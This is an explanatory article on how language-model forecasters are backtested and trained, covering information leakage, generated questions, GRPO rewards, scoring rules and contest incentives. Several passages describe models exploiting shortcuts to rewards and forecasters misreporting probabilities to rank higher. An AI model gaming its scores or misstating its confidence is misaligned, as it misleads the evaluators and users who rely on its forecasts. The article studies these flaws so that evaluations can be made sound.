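A stored page can still reveal the answer if the tester has the wrong date for the outcome, as with the Monaco Grand Prix, which took place the day before the recorded resolution. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) leaves a two-day gap between the last article a forecaster may read and the recorded close of the question. That gap would have excluded the report of the Monaco result. It also excludes two days of legitimate news, which matters most for questions where people learn a lot just before the close.

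Storing pages also doesn't solve the ranking problem if a live search engine orders them, as in FutureSearch's system. Paleka and colleagues suggest replacing the search engine with either TF-IDF or an embedding model from before the information cutoff. TF-IDF is a simple word-matching method that ranks a document higher if it uses the search terms often, with more weight on rare words. An embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers so that a search can match them by meaning. Neither ranking would reflect which events later became important. Both methods would probably find worse evidence than a modern search engine, so the forecaster would look less skilled than it would be in live use. Ye and colleagues' archive ranks posts with an embedding model from 2025, which predates the information cutoffs of its latest questions, the last of which is 31 January 2026.

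### The time traveller's questions

Paleka and colleagues explain the other main leak with a time traveller from 2035 who asks you whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade your answer immediately. You should say yes, because if nobody had found alien life by 2035, the traveller could not grade your answer yet.

A tester who picks questions because they have resolved is in the traveller's position. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether something will happen by the end of 2030, and 300 of the events eventually happen. By 1 December 2026, 50 have happened, and those questions have resolved yes. The other 950 are still open, because a question of this form normally can't resolve no until the deadline has passed. A tester who keeps only the resolved questions therefore gets only yes answers. The table compares three forecasters on those 50 questions and on the full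 set once the deadline has passed.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the 50 resolved questions | Brier score on all 1,000 in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says 30%, the true average | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The backtest ranks the three forecasters in the reverse of the correct order. The one that always answers yes looks perfect, the one that knows nothing comes second, and the only honest one comes last.

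Some questions instead reveal that the answer is no. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster given that question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because the question has already been resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

The forecaster has to know, or guess, that the question has already resolved, and the tester may reveal this by accident. The NATO question closed on 4 April 2023, the day Finland joined, but its title gave a deadline at the end of that year. Anyone who saw both dates could have guessed the answer. In *Forecasting*, a thread on the forum of the Autocast competition (2022), a participant noted that a model could score very well by leaning towards yes when a question closed long before the date in its text. The organisers agreed that this gave some signal on true-or-false questions and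 that good models should use it, but doubted that it was enough for a high score.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in two earlier test sets. The first is the set that later models outgrew, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of its questions resolved before their deadline in a way that gave the answer away, including one that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In the second set, whose questions had resolved by August 2024, the figure was at least 10%. If a forecaster would otherwise score 0.20 on such questions, spotting them all would improve its average score on the second set by 0.02, about the gap between two leading models.

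A few questions of this kind can distort measurements of human forecasters too. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined about 2,000 Metaculus events with known outcomes on 1 August 2024. Only 35 (1.7%) had a scheduled resolution date after that day, but they visibly changed the curve that compares forecasters' probabilities with how often the events happened. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), which left out 35 events for this reason, explains that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is calibrated only on all the questions together. Its probabilities will look too low for events that came sooner than people expected and too high for those still undecided after a long time.

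### Questions written from later news

A tester can avoid old questions by having a language model write new ones from recent news. The model reads an article about something that happened in November and writes a question that somebody could have asked in October. These questions tend to reveal their own answers, because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen.

Paleka and colleagues examined Daily Oracle, a set of questions that Hui Dai and colleagues generated from daily news. One question is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, and another is whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases. Nobody would have chosen these details beforehand, and a sensible forecaster who took the questions at face value would give a probability close to zero. A forecaster who knew the questions were generated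 from news would say yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions are this specific, though they call the estimate subjective.

To measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. The model was given no news and could not have read about the events. On Daily Oracle it was right up to about 80% of the time, though the paper is inconsistent about the details. The main text reports more than 80% on yes-or-no questions, while the appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. A model that knows nothing about the events should not do nearly so well on either format.

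When Paleka and colleagues generated their own four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55% right. On yes-or-no questions written by people, it got 55% right for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, another forecasting platform. Yes and no were equally common, so guessing would get 50%. The answers to human-written questions can therefore be predicted slightly from the questions alone, but much less than the answers to the generated ones.

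The results show that a shortcut exists, but not that larger models use it. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that removing these flaws would lower any published score. The danger is greater when developers train a model on such questions, because training rewards any method that gets the right answer.

Some question writers add an altered copy of each question with the opposite answer, so that always saying yes no longer works. Paleka and colleagues found that the altered questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks for a short answer, usually a name or a place, instead of a yes or no, so a forecaster can't benefit from favouring yes. It takes its articles from monthly snapshots of the news rather than online search, because publishers update articles and search rankings leak later information.

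Neither method changes which subjects the news covers. Suppose a company closes early in 2025. Reporters write little about it after that, so a question generator that uses the year's news is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could have been asked that question, and the right answer would have been zero. A test built from the news therefore contains too few companies that failed, and a forecaster that always predicts survival will score better than it should.

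### Choosing questions by their deadline

To prevent the time traveller's inference, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the day of the test. In practice, the tester selects questions by their deadlines and ignores when they resolved. A question with a deadline of 30 November 2026 is usable on 1 December whether the event happened in July or not at all. None of the 1,000 questions about 2030 is usable until 2031.

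This rule removes most long questions, and the knowledge cutoff already limits a backtest of a current model to a few months. The question about Queen Elizabeth shows how the two limits conflict. It became fair in April 2026, when she would have turned 100, but by then every leading model had been trained on text reporting her death in 2022.

A tester can also make the opposite mistake by dropping questions that resolved before the model's knowledge cutoff. Suppose 1,000 questions opened in January 2025 with a deadline of 30 November 2026, and 300 of the events happened, 200 of them before the cutoff. Dropping those 200 leaves 800 questions, of which 100 resolved yes. If the tester tells the model that it is January 2025, the right average forecast is 30%, but only 12.5% of the remaining questions resolved yes, so a model biased towards no will look better than a well-calibrated one. The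 tester can correct this by setting the forecast date just after the cutoff and telling the model that the question is still open, which a live forecaster on that date would also know.

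## How is a model trained on outcomes it has not seen?

Developers can use settled questions to train a forecaster as well as test it. They give a model evidence from before a cutoff, ask for a forecast, and use the known outcome only to score it. Training then makes forecasts that scored well more likely. Trained models have improved on questions kept out of training, but some of the gains may come partly from learning how often the answer is yes, or what happened during the training period.

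### The outcome as the only reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, build each training example from news:

1. They freeze a collection of English-language articles on a chosen date.
2. A language model reads the frozen articles and writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled days or weeks later.
3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and records whether the event happened. If it can't tell with confidence, they discard the question.
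4. The model in training reads the question and the earlier articles, reasons, and states a probability.
5. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

Gemini's mistakes add noise, but the forecaster can't raise its score by influencing Gemini, which never receives the forecasts. The question writer works only from earlier articles, so its questions should not reveal the outcome unless its own training data covered later events. Discarding unclear questions is riskier because news reports seldom mention things that didn't happen, so questions whose answer is no may be discarded more often.

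Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. They tested it on 500 questions of the same kind with cutoffs from February 2025 onwards, and on 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten groups by probability and averaged the gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

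| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat an untrained one seven times its size. However, the comparison did not include a forecaster that always gives the same probability. In a larger set the group later built with the same procedure, 27% of the answers were yes. If that was also true here, always predicting 27% would have scored about 0.197 on the generated questions, the same as the trained model. On those questions, the model may have learned little more than that the answer is usually no.

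Turtel and colleagues state that every training event came after the model's knowledge cutoff. But *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* points out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. Its developer released the weights only in April 2025, so the model could have read about some of the events. It probably remembered few outcomes, since before this training it scored about the same as a forecaster who always predicts 50%.

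### One training step

A single outcome doesn't show what probability the model should have given. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems in 2024, addresses this by comparing several attempts at the same question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ. The method scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average score to get the attempt's advantage. Training then makes the words of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

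Suppose a model makes four attempts and forecasts 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. With the Brier score as the reward (negative, because training maximizes rewards), the average is

(−0.64 − 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.01) / 4 = −0.2475.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage at a true probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
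| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.3925 | +0.3575 | −0.1675 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.0025 | +0.1475 | +0.0425 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.1575 | −0.0925 | +0.0825 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.2375 | −0.4125 | +0.0425 |

In this step the forecast of 0.9 gains most, although 0.7 may have been the better forecast. The forecast of 0.7 gains most over many events with a true probability of 0.7, so the method needs many questions. It also rewards or penalizes all of an attempt's reasoning, so a careful argument that ends in the wrong number becomes less likely too.

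The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This does little harm in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it distorts probabilities. If an event's true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.65 and 0.75 are equally far off, so training should favour neither. Without the division, the higher forecast's advantage is +0.03 when the event happens and −0.07 when it doesn't, which averages to zero. With the division, these become +1 and −1, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training favours 0.85 over 0.75 in the same way, and the model drifts towards certainty.

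*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between answers. In its experiments, the division worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right. Turtel and colleagues subtract the average but do not divide.

### Outcomes or market prices?

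*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) measured how much random outcomes slow learning. It used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One copy of a small model learned from the true answers. A second learned from a random draw for each problem, which was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. A third was rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. After 512 examples, the first copy got about 75% of the problems right and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged about 65% over repeated runs, so learning from random outcomes worked no better than rewarding format alone.

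Before that experiment, Levy had trained models on real outcomes from Metaculus and Manifold, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Using current Polymarket prices as the correct answers worked better. After training on the 512 busiest markets, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that the small model can imitate a market, but not that it can forecast better than one.

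Levy's result seems to contradict the success of Turtel and colleagues, who used a different method. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted dividing by the standard deviation, which Levy said had weakened the results for outcome-based training. An earlier project, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also trained a fairly small model on market outcomes and improved its Brier score from 0.214 to 0.197.

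Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that whether outcomes or market prices make better training labels depends on how many similar questions there are. If the true probability is 0.7, a single outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21, while a market price that is always 10 points off has an error of 0.01. Averaging 21 outcomes gives the same expected error as that price, and averaging more gives a smaller one. Prices are therefore better labels for rare events such as presidential elections, and outcomes are better for questions that recur every week. A model trained only on prices will also struggle to beat the market. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two, and warn that long training on the same outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

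### From 248,321 articles to 52,183 questions

Yes-or-no questions make the noise worse, because bad reasoning still has a good chance of reaching the right answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* therefore uses short-answer questions for its training set, OpenForesight. The process started with 248,321 articles from June 2023 to April 2025, of which 44% came from *Forbes* and 32% from the *Hindustan Times*. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions per article, and a second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked them.

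| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 writes the questions | 744,963 |
| Keep those that look ahead and that the article clearly answers | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove answers from the question texts | 150,500 |
| Filter by type of answer, dropping numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep those that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

DeepSeek-V3 had instructions not to reveal the answers, but more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word in the title, background or resolution rules. Llama-4-Maverick eliminated about 90% of these cases by replacing the revealing details with general wording or rejecting the question. A search for the exact answer then caught the rest.

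An exact search for the answer can't catch every leak. One sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's next prime minister by 17 July 2025. It doesn't name Yulia Svyrydenko, the answer, but it reveals that parliament will confirm somebody by that date, and a live forecaster would have had to estimate the chance of that too.

To test how much the filtering mattered, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on three different sets of questions. With 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting than before training. They suggest that it learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. With 30,000 questions whose text had been edited to remove the answers, the model improved. It improved more with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. Writing the whole training set cost $2,200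 in model fees.

The final version, OpenForecaster-8B, is Qwen3-8B trained on all 52,183 open questions plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The yes-or-no questions were added because training on open questions alone had not improved the model's Metaculus forecasts. With each question the model received up to five passages from a stored news archive, all published at least a month before the question resolved.

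The held-out test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, after the release of Qwen3. They came from five news outlets that the training set had not used, and the researchers did not look at the results until they had finished developing the model. The researchers began with 1,000 questions and dropped those that a strong model could not answer even with web search and those about events that newspapers had reported late. They checked the rest by hand.

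OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score on this test than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters. It was right more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than several other large models. All the models received the same passages, so the test measures only how well they reason from the evidence they are given.

The evidence on consistency is weaker. A consistent forecaster's probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to 100%. The paper's main text reports that two measures of inconsistency fell by 44% and 19% after training, but its detailed table gives reductions of 15% and 4%. The trained model was 46% worse by the first measure on the check that compares an event with its opposite.

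### Paying for a guess

An open question has no fixed list of options, so the model gives one answer y and a probability q that it is right. The Brier part of OpenForesight's reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

Suppose the model's best guess has a true probability of 0.1 and it honestly reports q = 0.1. The guess earns 0.19 one time in ten and loses 0.01 the other nine times, so it pays

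0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01

on average. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero pays exactly 0. The model therefore has almost no reason to guess, and if it never guesses, training can't show it which guesses work. After training on the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence to about 40% of the questions.

The researchers then added 1 to the reward for every right answer. This raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, while the reward for "Unknown" stayed at 0. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Accuracy rose, and the Brier part of the score was no worse.

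The extra reward doesn't depend on the reported probability q, so it doesn't encourage the model to overstate its confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest at q = p. A third version rewarded only right answers, which gave the model no reason to report honest probabilities. Its score on the Brier part fell below zero, worse than if it had always reported a probability of zero.

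### Which scoring rule should set the reward?

All strictly proper scoring rules favour the same honest forecast in theory, but a model learns from a limited number of attempts, and the rules penalise particular errors differently. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them by training GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions, once with each rule, and testing each version on 965 others. Two of the rules belong to a family called beta scores. Beta(2,8) concentrates the penalty on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast.

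| Rule used as the reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

A constant forecast of 27%, the share of yes answers in the training set, would have scored 0.204, so even the untrained model did better than that. Training with every scoring rule improved the model further. Beta(8,8) improved it least, perhaps because it barely distinguishes between forecasts of 5% and 15%, and most events in the test did not happen.

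Each row comes from a single training run, and results vary by chance between runs. Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic versions three times each. The Brier-trained models scored between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a much wider range than the 0.0005 gap between the two rules in the table. The average scores reversed the table's order, with 0.1651 for the logarithmic reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. The logarithmic reward still gave better calibration and less random variation in its forecasts, while the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about which events would happen.

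Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, found training steadier with the Brier reward than with the logarithmic one, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The post suggests this is because the Brier reward is bounded. If a model gives an event a 1% chance and the event happens, its Brier reward is −0.98 and its logarithmic reward is −4.6, so a few bad misses can dominate a training step under the logarithmic reward.

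Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" Mantic's research agents had already collected the evidence for each one. On a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, just ahead of the best general models Mantic tested. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0 on this scale, and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain means the probability the model typically gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added only 3 points.

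### Training the search as well

In most of these projects, the model learns only to turn evidence collected by somebody else into a probability. For *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained one model to collect the evidence as well. It searches a dated news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before it forecasts. It forecasts each event on several dates, with more articles available each time, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks.

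Ye and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper score, a forecaster's average shortfall is the sum of two gaps. The information gap is what the forecaster loses by missing useful evidence in the archive. The reporting gap is what it loses by drawing the wrong probability from the evidence it found. An outcome-based reward can reduce both gaps, but it doesn't show which one shrank. To find out, Ye and colleagues gave the evidence collected by one version of the model to another version, and found that training had improved both searching and forecasting.

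The base model was GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, before any of the training events were settled. On 230 later events, training raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, which here adds up the errors on every possible answer, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one date.

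### When one training question answers another

Suppose two training questions have a cutoff of 1 September. One asks who will win November's election, and the other asks who will be finance minister in January. If the model learns from the first question who won, it can use that to answer the second. Training then rewards it for remembering an outcome that nobody knew on 1 September.

Paleka and colleagues warn that sorting the questions by date doesn't fully solve this. By the time the model reaches a question about November, it has learned what happened up to October, so it practises forecasting a few weeks ahead even if the question was meant to be about an event several months away. They want a way to penalise memorised outcomes but do not have one.

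The OpenForesight researchers found no notable difference between training on sorted and shuffled questions. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model remembered nothing. Their final training run went through the questions five times, and sorting helps only on the first pass. Open questions may also leak less about their answers than yes-or-no ones. The score on a yes-or-no question reveals the answer at once, but the score on an open question confirms a name only if one of the model's eight attempts guesses it.

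Learning outcomes in training can also inflate a model's test score. To prevent this, every training outcome must come before the earliest information cutoff in the test. Mantic's published result does not meet this condition, because its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were not in the training set, but the model had learned the outcomes of other events during and after the test period, which may explain some of its 7-point gain.

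The future-as-label experiment has a smaller overlap. The last training forecasts date from 30 January 2025 and the first test forecasts from 1 February, but some of the training questions probably took weeks to resolve. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which uses 2,113 Polymarket questions to train a model to search the web, tests only on questions that resolved after every training question. This rule still allows some overlap if a test question's information cutoff is before the last training outcome.

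A developer can train a model on live questions, whose outcomes aren't known yet, so that it can't learn an outcome before forecasting it. The software in *FutureWorld* (2026) stores each forecast with its reasoning, fills in the reward when the outcome arrives, and only then updates the model. The drawback is that the developer has to wait for every reward.

### Forecasting company mergers

The projects above all mix many subjects. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, trained a model only on the outcomes of announced company takeovers. When a buyer offers $50 a share for a company that was trading at $30, the share price usually rises to somewhere between the two. An investor who buys at $46 makes money if the deal closes and loses money if it collapses. That price implies a probability of success of (46 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 80%.

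Jajal and colleagues collected 1,648 large deals announced between 2022 and 2025. Twelve AI agents researched each deal from dated company filings and other records, without using the open web. The researchers then trained GPT-4o by supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned to imitate written examples instead of learning from rewards for its own answers.

The examples were written with hindsight. After a deal had ended, an agent studied what happened and which early signs had mattered. A second model then wrote the report that an analyst should have written before the deal ended. It used hindsight only to choose which of the facts available at that point to emphasize.

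The target probabilities blended outcomes with market prices, much as Lee and colleagues recommend. Just after a deal's announcement, the market price had a weight of 30% and the outcome 70%, and the market's weight then shrank to zero. If market prices implied a 20% chance of failure just after the announcement and the deal later failed, the target probability of failure was 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 76%. This kept the model from learning to make certain predictions about deals whose outcomes nobody could have known.

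The test covered 404 deals announced from February 2025. Jajal and colleagues used a class-balanced Brier score, which gives the deals that ended badly for shareholders, about 14% of the deals, the same total weight as the rest.

| Forecaster | Class-balanced Brier score | Part due to poor calibration | Part due to not telling deals apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, recalibrated | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.183 |
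| GPT-4o before training | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o after training | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |

Almost all the improvement from training is in calibration. With the agents' research, GPT-4o was already better than the market at telling good deals from bad ones, and training did not improve this by this fairly coarse measure.

The balanced score also doesn't reward honest probabilities. A forecaster who always gave the true average, an 86% chance of a good outcome, would score 0.38, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Training on extra copies of failed deals, as Jajal and colleagues did, pushes forecasts in the direction this score favours. Their score worsened from 0.151 to 0.170 without the extra copies, to 0.183 without the hindsight, to 0.181 without the market prices in the targets, and to 0.177 with half the training data.

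## Can a forecaster score well without forecasting well?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true probabilities. But most contests and leaderboards reward rank, and a forecaster that takes a large gamble can come first more often than an honest one. A developer who picks the best of many systems from a single backtest may likewise pick one that was only lucky. Models also learn shortcuts to their training rewards, although no published test appears to have found a forecasting model gambling for rank on purpose.

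### Betting on one election

Suppose the answers to many questions depend on one election, in which candidates A and B each have a 50% chance of winning. Each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster who doesn't know the winner gives every question 50%. A gambler assumes that A will win and gives every question 90%.

| Forecaster | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if B wins | Average |
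|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler (90%) | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler's average score is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If another gambler bets on B, the honest forecaster never comes first. Adding questions doesn't help, because they all depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues show that the logarithmic score has the same problem. They add that a gambler might do better by betting on whichever result would make the other questions easier to predict.

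Human contestants already choose forecasts to win prizes. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. In an explanation quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), he said he modelled both the games and what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

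A forecaster can improve its chance of a top finish by misreporting its probabilities, even when the questions are unrelated. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities faced 30 others. When it reported those probabilities honestly, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

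### Picking the winner of one backtest

A developer who tests many systems on one backtest and keeps the best is also running a contest, even if no system is trying to gamble. Suppose ten systems each lean towards one candidate at random. The chance that at least one leans towards the winner is 99.9%, so the developer will almost certainly keep a system that scored 0.09. On questions about the next election, that system's expected score is 0.41.

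Selecting the top scorer also overstates its skill when the questions are independent. Suppose 20 systems forecast 200 questions that each have a true probability of 0.7, and every forecast is 10 percentage points too high or too low at random. Each system's expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than that of a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. But the gap varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so the best of the 20 will on average score about 0.002 better than that forecaster.

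AI systems that trade shares can also score well without skill. An agent that simply buys will look skilled in any year when prices rise. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cites a study of Chinese shares, KTD-Fin, in which agents earned most of their returns from movements of the whole market or of broad types of share, not from choosing individual shares well. It also warns that when a benchmark tests many combinations of agent and prompt, luck alone will make a few of them look skilled.

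Paleka and colleagues recommend several backtests with different starting dates. Changing only the dates on which questions resolve is not enough, because two backtests that both start in September 2024 depend on the same US presidential election, even if one covers early 2025 and the other late 2025. In the example above, a gambler has to guess more than three quarters of the elections correctly to beat the honest forecaster's average. The chance of doing so is 50% with one election, 19% with five and 5.5% with ten.

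Developers of current models can rarely run ten separate backtests, because the usable period after the knowledge cutoff is only a few months. They can still choose a system on one period and report its score on another, so that the luck that got it chosen doesn't inflate the reported score. Margins of error should also reflect how many separate events the test covers. *Forecast-Dojo*, for example, covers 797 combinations of event and date but only 230 events, and it estimates its margins by resampling whole events. This accounts for repeated forecasts of the same event, but not for different events that depend on the same election.

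### Contests that keep honesty optimal

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning the prize is

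1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows the difference between scoring well and forecasting well. An event has a true probability of 50%. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob forecasts 90% and Charlie forecasts 10%.

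| Forecaster | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Lottery chance if the event happens | Lottery chance if it does not | Average lottery chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (50%) | 0% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Bob (90%) | 50% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie (10%) | 50% | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

If the best score wins, Alice can't win with the correct forecast, but she could raise her chance to 50% by claiming certainty. In the lottery, claiming certainty would lower her chance from 38.7% to 30.3%. She controls only her own score in the lottery's formula, and under a proper scoring rule her expected score is highest when she reports what she believes.

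With many questions, the organizer can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest rule can reliably identify the best forecaster if every question depends on one election.

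The lotteries need very many questions. Frongillo and colleagues derive a number that is always enough to find a forecaster whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. For 100 forecasters and a 5% chance of failure, that number is about 444,000. If everyone were honest, choosing the forecaster with the best score would need at most about 1,520 questions. The Kaggle contest that Landgraf won had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions.

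Frongillo and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises smoothly with its total score, so no single bold forecast can decide the contest. Forecasters may still gain by reporting something slightly different from what they believe, but straying from their true belief by more than a set limit always lowers their chance of winning. The number of questions this method needs grows slowly with the number of forecasters, as it does when everyone is honest.

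These rules suit contests with a prize. They are harder to apply to a public leaderboard, where developers compete for the publicity of being first and few would accept a random ranking.

### Skipping questions and averaging over time

A forecaster that may choose its questions can improve its average by skipping hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if it knows the probability exactly, because its expected score on those questions would be worse than 0.16. A benchmark can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question.

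Averaging over time can also turn a proper rule into an improper one. When Sempere and Lawsen wrote, Good Judgment Open and related platforms averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and if it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves no. If the event happens, the first two weeks count for the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports q during those weeks, and 0% afterwards, has an expected score of

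0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q².

If the score is averaged only over the time before the question resolves, the best report is 74%, with an expected score of 0.026 (lower is better), while the honest report of 10% scores 0.081. Dividing the total score by the full period the question was scheduled to run, even if it resolves early, makes 10% the best report again. A backtest that takes forecasts on several dates needs the same correction if it averages only over the dates before the question resolved.

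### Copying the crowd

A forecaster can also score well by repeating other people's forecasts. Prediction platforms publish their users' forecasts, which may appear in a model's training data or search results. For example, Manifold users have been forecasting since May 2023 whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that matches human forecasters on such a question may have copied their forecast.

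Copying works because the average of several forecasts scores better than the individual forecasts do on average. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, someone who copies the average of 70% scores 0.027 better than the three do on average, whether or not the event happens. Metaculus also rewarded people for forecasting many questions. One of the paper's two authors, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought that someone who always copied the community median could reach the top 100 within months.

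Paleka and colleagues propose measuring a system's edge over the crowd, which is how much better it scores than the crowd's forecast at the same moment. The tester can then show the system the crowd's forecast, because copying it gives an edge of zero. *Forecast-Dojo* hides market probabilities from its agents to test their independent judgment, though a news article in its archive could still quote the odds. On Wang and colleagues' questions, the leading agents matched the market consensus when they could retrieve evidence, but every model trailed it without retrieval. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the evidence quoted other people's forecasts.

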